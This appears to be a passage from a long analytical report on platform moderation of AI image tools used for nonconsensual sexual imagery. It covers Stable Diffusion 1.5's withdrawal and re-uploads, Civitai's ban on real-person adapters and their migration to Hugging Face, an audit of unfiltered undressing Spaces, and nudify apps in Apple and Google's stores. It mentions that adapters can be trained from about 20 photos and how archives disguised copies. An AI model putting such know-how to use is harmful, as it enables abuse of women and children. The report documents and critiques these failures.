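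Hugging Face was blocked in China at the time, which made the removals look worse. The company confirmed the block in October 2023 and said there was little it could do about government regulations, according to *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China* (Matsakis, 2023). A project that monitors Chinese censorship dated the start of the block to May 7, 2023 (Rest of World, 2024). That was three months before the notice about the singing model, so the removal could not have been meant to prevent the block. No public evidence shows that Hugging Face removed the models in the hope of being unblocked, though a company might do so. The software project that sent the singing-model notice had also sent one about a Xi voice model in August 2022, well before the block.

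Chinese law may have had an indirect influence. The uploader of the singing model, *XiJinPing_Singing*, credited it on its page to someone living in China and asked users not to make songs insulting Xi, to avoid causing that person trouble. People in that position have good reason to add a ban on politics to whatever they publish, and when a platform enforces the ban, it applies to users everywhere.

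### Stable Diffusion 1.5

An earlier attempt to remove the fourth model had failed. Runway, a New York company, uploaded version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion to Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, called the upload a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove it. Chaumond flagged the page in *Legal issue(s)* and asked both companies to explain themselves in public, but left the model up. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing. Stability withdrew its request. Nobody had answered the owner's claim in the LLaMA case, but Runway had helped to create Stable Diffusion and said so.

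In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, a large index of web images used to train the model, included links to child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download (Fortune, 2023). In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn wrote that this version's training data combined abuse images, sexual images of adults and ordinary photographs of children. Thorn also wrote that versions of it trained further on adult pornography remained the most popular choice in dark-web abuse communities.

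Hugging Face prohibited all sexual content involving minors but did not treat the model as such content. When two AI safety specialists asked why it still hosted the model, a spokesperson said that the company did not tolerate abuse material and recommended a safer variant. The two describe the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai told them it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse, although child-safety organisations had been publishing such evidence for over a year.

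Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself, and Runway told reporters the removal was a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests the question had some effect, but Runway did not say so.

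Nobody had ruled that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unacceptable when Runway withdrew it, so a new upload broke no rule. The licence also gave everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and distribute the weights. With GPT-4chan, Hugging Face had decided to block the model itself, so staff could refuse anything on the site that led back to it.

A copy was on Hugging Face by September 7, nine days after the withdrawal. In July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page gave an error, and another user recommended a replacement with the same content. The uploader of a third version, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, wrote on its page that the file was identical to Runway's and was there for purposes such as testing old models.

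Some people did stop downloading the model, and may have stopped using it. The original had over 6 million downloads in the month before its removal. The main replacement had 3.77 million recent downloads in an April 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, and 2.36 million in Hugging Face's figures that November. The withdrawal can explain only part of the fall, because download counts include automated requests and newer image models would have drawn users away anyway.

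A ban by Hugging Face would have gone further, because staff could have matched identical files and removed them as they appeared. It would also have harmed many people who used the model for ordinary pictures or research, without affecting offenders who already had it. It might have stopped newcomers who look for a model on a well-known site and take what they find there. In August 2026 the model was still on Hugging Face, where one copy's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as a mirror of the version Runway withdrew.

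## Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai deleted tens of thousands of small models at once, mostly adapters for depicting real people, whereas GPT-4chan, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were each a single, well-known model.

### Adapters of people, and bounties for them

Civitai works much like a social network. Users upload models, post pictures they made with them, and like and tip one another's work. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

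Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 Civitai models published up to the end of 2024. All but about 10,000 were adapters, and 33,804 of the adapters had a "person of interest" flag, meaning they copied an identifiable person's likeness. They named 8,243 of these people by using three language models and keeping a name only when at least two gave the same one. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

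Civitai's rules at the time dealt mainly with the pictures on its own site. Users could not show a real person in "any mature or suggestive context", and anyone could ask the site to remove their likeness. But users could upload adapters of strangers without asking them, as well as adapters for particular sex acts. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people downloaded one of each, combined them on their own computers or rented servers, and posted the results to porn sites and Telegram. Each file complied with the rules, and Civitai could not see the abuse because it happened off the site.

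In October 2023 Civitai began letting users pay others to make models. A user posts a "bounty" with a description of the model or picture they want, example images, and a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. Other users submit entries, and the winner takes the reward. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025. Most asked for adapters, and 84% ended with an award. The average payment was between five and six dollars, though comments suggest that some requesters paid more privately.

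Of these bounties, 323 asked for a real person, and 289 of those asked for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but an adapter made for a harmless request can still produce explicit pictures once it is on a user's computer. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported a bounty for a private person with almost no public presence online. An Instagram influencer targeted by another bounty told the site, "I don't know what measures I could take".

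Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found them on the site when they wrote up their results. Civitai's notice for such requests reminded users to keep the images suitable for work and told the person depicted how to request removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones. In four cases the requester claimed the likeness was their own or their spouse's. One said so only after other users had objected, and Civitai gave the spouse no way to confirm the claim.

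### What the Oxford researchers counted

The fullest count of these models before the ban comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. It found 34,439 Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic used different labels and reached a similar total, so the count is probably about right.

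Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. The subjects were mostly film and television actors (46) and musicians (25), followed by adult performers and internet personalities. The "celebrity" tag was applied loosely, however. More than 1,000 of the "celebrities" also had an Instagram tag, and one of them had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Uploaders said little about sexual use. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). These numbers are best read as a minimum, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people and uploaders had good reason not to mention sexual use. Some mentioned it anyway, including one whose description of a model of an adult performer said that its explicit training pictures had biased it towards explicit results.

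The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts had posted only one model, and one had posted 975. Tips on all the models totaled roughly $1,500, so money earned on the site can't have been much of a motive.

In the second part of the study, the researchers compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They searched both sites for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs. They dropped variants with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions.

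| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 7,119 | 3,872 |
| Of these, models of a real person | 799 (11%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| Flux variants examined | 3,072 | 1,286 |
| Of these, models of a real person | 1,085 (35%) | 186 (14%) |

The two sites' percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters and the Hugging Face sample also included other kinds of variant. Still, Civitai had 1,884 models of real people and Hugging Face had 197, and about 96% of these models depicted women. The release of the image model Flux in August 2024 made the problem grow faster. That December, 44% of the Flux adapters that users uploaded to Civitai depicted a real person.

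### What a deleted adapter costs to replace

Some of the popular models in the Oxford study used about 200 pictures of their subject, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. One online tutorial advertised that the whole process takes 15 minutes on a good home computer. A beginner would need longer, but the order of magnitude is credible. The pictures are also easy to get. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose uploaders said they had taken the training images from the target's own social media accounts.

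A man fixated on one particular woman can replace a deleted adapter in an evening, or could have paid someone a few dollars to do it. But fewer than 3,000 accounts uploaded the files behind nearly 15 million downloads, so the great majority of users took a finished file, and many of them might not have bothered to make one. A takedown therefore does much more to stop these users than to stop the determined man.

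### How payment companies forced the ban

Civitai had tightened its rules several times before, usually after bad publicity. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that Civitai's image generator had begun blocking requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. The generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities when the reporters tested it. OctoML, a cloud company, ended its business with Civitai around the same time.

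In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes. Models of real people lost only their earnings and some of their visibility, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This was an odd ranking of harms, since many of the banned pictures showed no real person. Civitai may have been guessing at what the processors wanted, or the processors may have cared more about how the site looked than about consent.

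The concessions did not keep Civitai's card processor from leaving. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the industry labels generative AI sites high risk, especially if users can post adult content, even when it is legal. The processor left a day early. When asked why it didn't reverse the April rules, Civitai replied that specialist processors would not begin talks without them.

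The full ban followed on May 22. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) covered any model or image of a real person, famous or private, however innocent. It also covered fan art of a film character who looks like the actor, and gave Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones as an example. Civitai attributed the ban to its payment partners, which required the change that same week, and to tightening laws, including the American Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act. The payment partners probably mattered more, because they set the deadline.

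The new rule was much easier to apply than a purpose test like GitHub's, because staff only had to decide whether a model showed a real person. It also banned models used for political satire and models that people wanted of themselves. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return. As Maiberg noted, automated systems can't recognise a face that is not well known, so the rule protects film stars better than private people.

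404 Media reported in July that Wagner and Cetinic's data showed at least 50,000 deletions. That fits the Oxford figures. Uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models a month at the end of 2024, and at that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by the time of the ban.

Civitai's relationship with its original payment processor ended, and the site turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) announced card payments on a separate site without sexual content, while the main site kept its adult material and used a different kind of Buzz for it. In a later post, Civitai recalled doubting that it would ever get standard payment processing, and wrote that compliance partners like to see a site's controls. The ban on models of real people had not by itself brought card payments back to the main site. The processors seem to have objected mainly to pornography,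 whether or not it depicted a real person.

Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models of real people in about a month, after press reports since 2023 had failed to. Payment companies also led a competing site to "temporarily" restrict pornographic models and models of celebrities in July, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But the same companies have pushed lawful work off the internet too. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises their pressure on the games shop Itch.io and their long record of discriminating against sex workers, while treating the Civitai models as a case of real harm. Civitai never named the processor that left. The ban was good for the women depicted by the models, but they can't count on payment companies to protect them, since a site that keeps its pornography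 separate may satisfy a processor and still host their likenesses.

### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai introduced its restrictions in steps, which gave users a month's warning. The day after the April rules, a large batch of Civitai models appeared on an archive site. Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the models with a prohibited or restricted use that the archive gained that month were added on that day. After the May announcement, members of a Telegram channel for fake pornography urged one another to save as many models of real people as they could. Many were too late. Maiberg searched for the models and found that they were already gone, and a member of one archiving group complained that "many thousands" could not be backed up.

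By July, more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, and hundreds of volunteers were still adding more. Some shared software that automated the copying. The pages had names such as "Test model" and did not mention whom the files depicted, so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. People instead found the models through a separate website, run by the volunteers, that matched each deleted Civitai model to its copy and showed sample pictures.

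Moderation that relies on user reports misses this arrangement, because visitors to the page see nothing to report. The arrangement was still in use in 2026, when Wang and colleagues traced the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Of these, 80% had an empty description or none, and staff or uploaders had marked only about 12% of the repositories with harmful files as not suitable for all audiences.

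404 Media's reporter found the copies with a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic, which listed each deleted model's name, old address and hash, a code computed from the contents of a file. Hugging Face could have compared those hashes with the hashes of files on its own servers, which would identify copies even under disguised names. This method finds only exact copies, but an archive collects exact copies, and Wang and colleagues found two repositories with the same 9,982 files. There is no public sign that Hugging Face asked for the spreadsheet.

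### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and its rules on models of real people were less clear than Civitai's. The policy that Hawkins and colleagues read barred content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover every adapter in their sample. By July 2025, 404 Media could find no explicit ban on models of real people, only one on sexual content made without consent. If both readings are correct, Hugging Face narrowed its rule at about the time Civitai widened its own.

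Even the narrower rule covered some of the material. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models with explicit file names, including one for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it must predate Civitai's ban. The uploaders were few and easy to identify, and one mentioned the archive project in a profile. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it on the site or by email. Tousignant did not say whether the company was searching for such models itself.

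Hugging Face executives had written in Teen Vogue a year earlier that fake pornography was a "massively harmful practice", but the company was waiting for journalists to send it links to the models. Shortly before publication, Transformer sent it a list. Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, and left the prolific uploaders' accounts open. It did not follow the links to the same users' other uploads, and more of their models were still online when the reporters looked again.

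By June 2026 Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content posted by the users in the earlier investigation, including the model of the actress, although most of the accounts still existed. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found another user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included the former cabinet official, sitting members of Congress and one of the country's top judges. Many were women close to the Republican Party, and one had campaigned for laws against such images. Hugging Face had put no age restriction on the files and did not reply to Transformer before publication.

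Transformer does not trace these adapters to Civitai, so they are poor evidence that Civitai's ban failed. They do show that Hugging Face was still missing easy cases. The file names indicated that the adapters were meant for a model used mainly to make pornography, so staff could have found them with a text search and removed them under a simple test of purpose. Distributing such tools was still not explicitly illegal in the United States or Britain, although Britain had passed a law against it that was not yet in force.

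### What the ban achieved

The pessimistic reading is that the ban only moved the models. Wagner and Cetinic point out that thousands of them ended up on Hugging Face, where enforcement depends largely on reports. New ones are cheap to make. Within weeks, anyone who knew the right forum could find the copies, with sample pictures.

Before the ban, Civitai was the place where people found these models, compared them, tipped their makers and, for a time, paid for new ones. The pages for the copies on Hugging Face offered none of this. 404 Media found 5,000 copies there, a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, although others may have survived elsewhere. One prolific maker of fake pornography said on Telegram that the removals "really affect me". Openly labelled models of real people have probably become rarer too. In 2026 Wang and colleagues found 935 on eight hubs, compared with over 34,000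 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024, though much of the gap must come from their narrower keyword search.

The ban's effect is uncertain because nobody has measured how many people still download these adapters or how many fake images they make. Judging by the ratio of uploaders to downloads before the ban, it probably deterred many casual users, and it would have deterred more if Hugging Face had checked for copies in the first weeks. It did least for a woman whose classmate or former partner wants fake nudes of her. He already has the photographs, never needed Civitai, and can use undressing tools that run in a web browser instead of making an adapter.

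## Undressing tools run on Hugging Face's own pages

Hugging Face hosts some of these browser tools itself, as Spaces. When a visitor uploads a photo to an image-editing Space and types a request, both go to a server, where the Space's code passes them to a model and sends the edited picture back to the browser. Many Spaces are free, and by July 2026 Hugging Face had 1.5 million Spaces of all kinds.

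A Space normally runs on servers that Hugging Face provides, so the company could check the visitor's request and photo before the model runs, and the generated image before the visitor receives it. It can't make these checks on a downloaded model. Hugging Face already bans sexual content made without consent or involving minors, so the checks would enforce existing rules.

One user had warned on Hugging Face's forum, in a post titled *Urgent Community Concern*, that people could turn photos of strangers into explicit pictures because Spaces had no strict limits on such content.

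### The audit of July 2026

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, tested Spaces in the summer of 2026 and reported the results in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers began by looking for filters. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative tool, up to 100 in each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces reviewed, only 3%, or about 15, checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the visitor's request or photo.

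Most of those 15 or so used the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, which blocks explicit pictures and shows an error message. Hardly any creators used it, even though visitors to a Space don't control its code and so can't switch the filter off, as people who download the model can.

The 3% figure covers only filters that creators wrote into their Spaces. The review would miss a model that refuses such requests, or a filter run by an outside service that the Space uses. It also included tools that generate pictures from text alone. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other 97% can all undress people.

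The second test addressed that question for a much smaller group. The researchers tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest. The ranking sorts by what Hugging Face calls relevance, although some news reports called these the most popular or most used tools. This is still a sensible way to choose, since visitors see these Spaces first. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and the same short, plain request to undress her, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine complied.

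This was a small test, with one request to each model. Different wording might have led some of the seven to refuse, or the other two to comply. But the researchers used no special skills, so a beginner who tried the first few results would probably have succeeded.

According to the technology magazine WIRED, most of the tested tools were presented as general image editors. Leonie Oehmig, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told the magazine that many image models were trained on sexual images from the internet and can make explicit content unless someone adds safeguards. A general editor can therefore undress people even if nobody built it to. A rule like GitHub's, which judges tools by their purpose, would allow such an editor. But a good editor doesn't need this ability, since Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts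 the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

Other pages would have failed even a lenient purpose test. Bouchaud and Semenzin found Spaces made specifically to undress people, and posts that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. Staff could have removed these under the existing policy without new technology.

### What visitors asked for

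To find out how people use such tools, the researchers published several decoy image-editing Spaces. The pages did not advertise sexual uses and told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. Each page recorded the visitor's request and returned an error message instead of a picture.

In one week the decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, classified them, and the researchers checked some by hand.

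| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undress or sexualise the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 620 |
| Target a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involve a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The percentages are easy to misread because they don't all cover the same set of requests. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), for example, gives the 83% figure but omits the fact that it applies only to the sexual requests. About 61% of all requests sought to undress or sexualise someone, and about 5% targeted a minor.

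Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the AI model may have misclassified some requests and that they could not tell how many of the people in the photos were real. Judging age from a photo is also error-prone, although at least one request stated that the child was eight. The audit left out private and gated Spaces, and Hugging Face may have changed its moderation since.

The 73% is a doubtful lower bound for the share of explicit content that such Spaces handle. The researchers call it one because they had not marketed their own Space as sexual. But almost any photo editor can remove a background, while mainstream tools block requests to undress a classmate, so new Spaces may attract many people who are trying one tool after another. The error message also gave visitors a reason to reword their request and try again. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet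 addresses, so they couldn't tell whether the 1,081 submissions came from hundreds of people or from a few dozen persistent ones.

Even on the most sceptical reading, a handful of unadvertised pages received around 50 sexual requests about apparent children in one week. Civitai's users mostly wanted film stars and musicians, whose names the site's staff could search for. But nearly all the decoys' visitors submitted pictures of people who were not recognisable, so a list of banned names would not protect, for example, a woman whose colleague uploads her holiday photo.

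### The reactions

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. WIRED reported on July 28 that the company had not answered numerous questions about its moderation. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company, though WIRED couldn't establish whether its inquiry was the reason. A year earlier, Hugging Face had similarly removed some of the likeness models that Transformer sent it.

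Hugging Face seems to have commented soon afterwards. A July 30 letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cites WIRED for two statements by the company. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" among some developers of image-editing tools in adopting safeguards, which it said it was working to address. It also said that filtering requests or scanning pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible.

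Hassan asked Hugging Face to answer by August 20. Her questions were more precise than most of the press coverage:

- What review did an image-editing Space go through before the public could use it?
- How many Spaces had Hugging Face identified as able to make NCII, and how many had it removed or otherwise acted against?
- Had the company ever tried to filter requests or scan outputs, and if so, what exactly had prevented it?
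- Who is responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the Space's creator, the model's developer or an outside service provider?
- How can a person tell Hugging Face that someone used one of its hosted tools to make such pictures of them?

Hassan was the committee's senior member from the minority party, so she could ask for answers but not compel them.

Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the matter to the European Commission, Pharos (the police service that handles reports of illegal online content) and Arcom (the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms), according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The Commission said it was examining the findings, which is some way short of opening a formal case, and pointed to the EU's laws on online platforms and AI, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on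 EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*.

On August 5, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make NCII. The researchers had run it on Hugging Face Spaces and found some that could. They believe a system of this kind would substantially reduce the risk.

### Whether moderation is the creator's job

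Hugging Face described the problem as a gap among developers, treating safeguards as something for each Space's creator to add. There is a case for this, since the creator knows what the tool is for, and a tool for medical images or life drawing needs a different filter from one that restores old family photos. A Space can also be almost any kind of program. Some pass the visitor's request to a model on another company's servers, so Hugging Face may never handle the finished picture in a form it can easily check.

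The main evidence against leaving protection to creators is that nearly all of them had done nothing. Many are students, researchers or hobbyists who put a demonstration online and moved on. A filter takes some work to set up and sometimes blocks harmless pictures, and the creator gets little in return. Some creators want the tool to undress people. The decoys also show that a Space's creator can record what visitors upload, so a malicious one could build a collection of photos of women and children.

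The code of a public Space is usually open, so another user can also copy it, remove the creator's filter and publish the result as a new Space. If Hugging Face ran the filter itself, the filter would apply to the copy as well. AI Forensics recommended such central filters on requests, uploaded photos and finished pictures or video, according to Europa Press. Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes in and out.

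"Easily" is probably too strong for 1.5 million different programs, and Hugging Face may be right that no single filter would work on all of them. But it doesn't need one, because the risk is concentrated in tools that accept a photo of a person and return an altered picture. Hugging Face already sorts image-editing Spaces into their own category. Many Spaces use Gradio, an interface library that Hugging Face owns, which has standard components for uploading and displaying images. The company could add a check to those components and require it for public image editors that run on its servers. Checking a finished picture takes far less computing than generating one.

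The prototype further weakens the technical objection because it doesn't depend on reading visitors' requests. Hugging Face could periodically send each public image editor a test picture, as AI Forensics did, and check the result. This would also work for Spaces that rely on an outside service.

Removing every Space that failed such a test would be excessive, since it would have taken down seven of the nine leading image editors in the audit, most of which have ordinary uses. Hugging Face could instead suspend each Space until its creator adds a filter. Staff have offered to reinstate a flagged Space on similar terms, and the company could do so routinely, starting with the Spaces at the top of its own ranking.

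Filtering would block some legitimate uses. Hugging Face permits sexual content made with consent, but software can't tell whether the woman in a photo agreed. A filter against all nudity would block artists and adults who make erotic pictures of imaginary people. A narrower filter could compare the uploaded picture with the generated one and block the result only if a clothed person had been undressed. It would still stop people from undressing themselves in their own photos, but that is a small loss compared with the harm to people who never agreed. This difficulty doesn't arise with children, because consent is irrelevant there.

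Privacy is a more serious objection. Companies and researchers use private Spaces for confidential work, and many would not want Hugging Face to inspect everything they upload. That is a good reason to exempt private Spaces from filtering and to avoid storing the photos a filter checks. It doesn't justify leaving public image editors unfiltered, particularly when their creators can already record visitors' photos.

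The visitors to the decoys had chosen a browser tool, and at least some of them presumably lacked the equipment or patience for anything harder. A platform filter would stop those people when they tried to use the tool, which removing model weights cannot do. Others would get around the filter by running a model at home or going to a dedicated undressing site.

User reports are a poor substitute. People can come across an adapter's page, but a picture made in a Space goes straight to the visitor's browser and leaves no public trace on the site. Only the visitor, the Space's creator and Hugging Face are in a position to notice when one is made. The woman in the picture may never see it, and if she does, she is unlikely to know which of 1.5 million Spaces produced it.

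## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores

Unlike Hugging Face, Apple and Google check every app before the public can download it, and both ban apps that undress people in photos. One research group searched for such apps three times between January and October 2026 and found them in both stores each time.

### App review and the stores' rules

Developers submit a phone app to the store with a description, screenshots and answers to questions about its content. The store checks the app, partly by machine and partly by hand, then publishes it or sends it back with objections. It also reviews updates. But many AI apps alter photos on the developer's servers, where the developer can change the model, filters or menus without submitting an update.

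Google Play bans "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer calls the app a prank. Like GitHub's rule, this ban depends on an app's purpose. Google also requires apps that offer generative AI to block prohibited content, whatever their advertised purpose. Until October 2026, Apple relied on a broad ban on offensive, pornographic or "just plain creepy" material and had no specific safety rule for generative AI (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026, *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*).

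The stores can earn money in two ways from an app that breaks their rules. They take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, including subscriptions, and they sell advertisements that appear among the search results.

### January 2026: 64 apps

The Tech Transparency Project is a research group that belongs to the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability. For its first report, *Broken Promises*, the group searched both stores for undressing software and tested dozens of the top results, plus others from a list compiled by CNBC. The testers uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional, clothed women. They asked image and video generators to undress the woman, and they asked face-swapping apps to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features. If an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

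They found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. The group's next report gives the total as more than 100, which counts those 38 twice. The category was broader than "nudify" suggests and included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing.

Some of the apps looked harmless. One made talking avatars and dance videos, and Apple's store rated it suitable for children as young as nine. Another, which let people try on outfits, had over 10 million downloads and a rating for all ages. This second app detected that the image it had made was explicit and blurred it, but invited the user to tap to see it.

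After CNBC and the researchers contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 of the 47 nudify apps in its store (60%), while the researchers counted 27 (57%). Apple warned the developers of other apps that it would remove those apps unless the problems were fixed. Google removed 31 of the 55 in its store (56%) within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several.

Those percentages leave out apps whose developers fixed them. The maker of the dress-up app said its Android version now had stronger nudity detection for both uploaded and finished pictures. When the researchers retested three of the January apps a few months later, none still produced nudes, but all three produced bikini pictures. These developers were evidently able to add a filter but did so only after someone complained.

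The stores' weak enforcement probably has more to do with the work of testing thousands of photo and video apps and arguing with their developers than with income from nudify apps, which the group suggests may explain it. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' cut was at most about $35 million over several years, a weak motive for two companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

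### April 2026: search results and advertisements

In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined whether the stores' own search and advertising led people to the apps. Testers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, entered seven search terms, and tested the first ten apps that each search returned. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could undress a woman in a photo, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's.

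The stores' advertising and search suggestions are more damaging for Apple and Google than the fact that searches for undressing software find some. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for an app that could make nudes, although Apple sells and places those advertisements itself and prohibits adult themes in them. Google showed a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them plainly pornographic. One offered to turn a portrait into a video of forced sex. Both stores also suggested search terms as the testers typed, which led to nine undressing apps in Apple's store and two in Google's.

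Google had some warning of this. According to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*, the site had reported in 2024 on promoted results for such apps in Google searches. The advertising was the easiest part of the problem to fix, because a company can stop selling ads against a search term without judging any individual app.

Apple removed 15 apps after the researchers and Bloomberg sent it their findings. It also contacted the developers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). Apple's list therefore had at least 21 apps, more than the 18 in the main test, so Apple removed at most 71% of the apps on it. Google said it had suspended many of the apps. The researchers counted seven removals, at most 35% of at least 20 apps.

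Later accounts mix up several of these numbers. Shopifreaks attributes "over 100 apps" to the April report, but that was the January total, which included double counting. Daffalla and colleagues say the group found 31 apps across the two stores, but 31 was the number of April apps rated suitable for minors.

### The San Francisco letters

In July 2026 the San Francisco City Attorney, who handles the city's civil lawsuits, sent a letter about nudify apps. According to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), an automated news summary, the city asked Apple to remove eight apps. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reported on July 18 that Apple had taken down several after "legal action". The City Attorney's request carries a legal threat that a researcher's list does not, partly because AB 621, a California law, can make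 companies liable for knowingly serving deepfake pornography businesses. However, the request was narrow. When the Tech Transparency Project next tested Apple's store, one account reached 61 apps.

### October 2026: accounts for a 13-year-old

Testers for the third report, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, two with each company. They turned on parental controls for one account with each company, which limited the boy to apps rated for his age and required a parent account to approve downloads and purchases. The testers entered 14 search terms and tried the first 15 apps from each search.

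Both stores blocked the four most explicit searches, and Apple blocked a fifth. The remaining searches, mostly ordinary terms for photo editors, video generators and similar tools, still led the boy's accounts to 135 different apps that could show a person nude, partly nude, or in a bikini or lingerie.

EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the boy's account reached 61 apps on Apple's store without parental controls and 24 with them. On Google's store it reached 47 without controls and 51 with them, so the controls didn't help there. The testers played a parent who approved any app with a suitable age rating. Some parents would be stricter, but they would have had little information to judge by, because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. The testers could also buy paid features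 with gift cards without the parent account getting an alert. Apple said those purchases should have needed approval and that it was investigating.

By September 28, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google had removed six. The total number of these apps for each company isn't public, but the results for each account give a range. Apple's two accounts together reached 61 to 85 different apps, so Apple had removed between 29% and 41%. For Google the range is 51 to 98 apps, so it had removed between 6% and 12%.

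| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the testers looked | Searches plus a list from CNBC | First ten results for seven terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts |
| Apple: apps found | 47 | 18 in the main test, more through suggestions | 61 to 85 |
| Apple: removed | 27 (57%) | 15 (at most 71%) | 25 (29–41%) |
| Google: apps found | 55 | 20 in the main test, more through suggestions | 51 to 98 |
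| Google: removed | 31 (56%) | 7 (at most 35%) | 6 (6–12%) |

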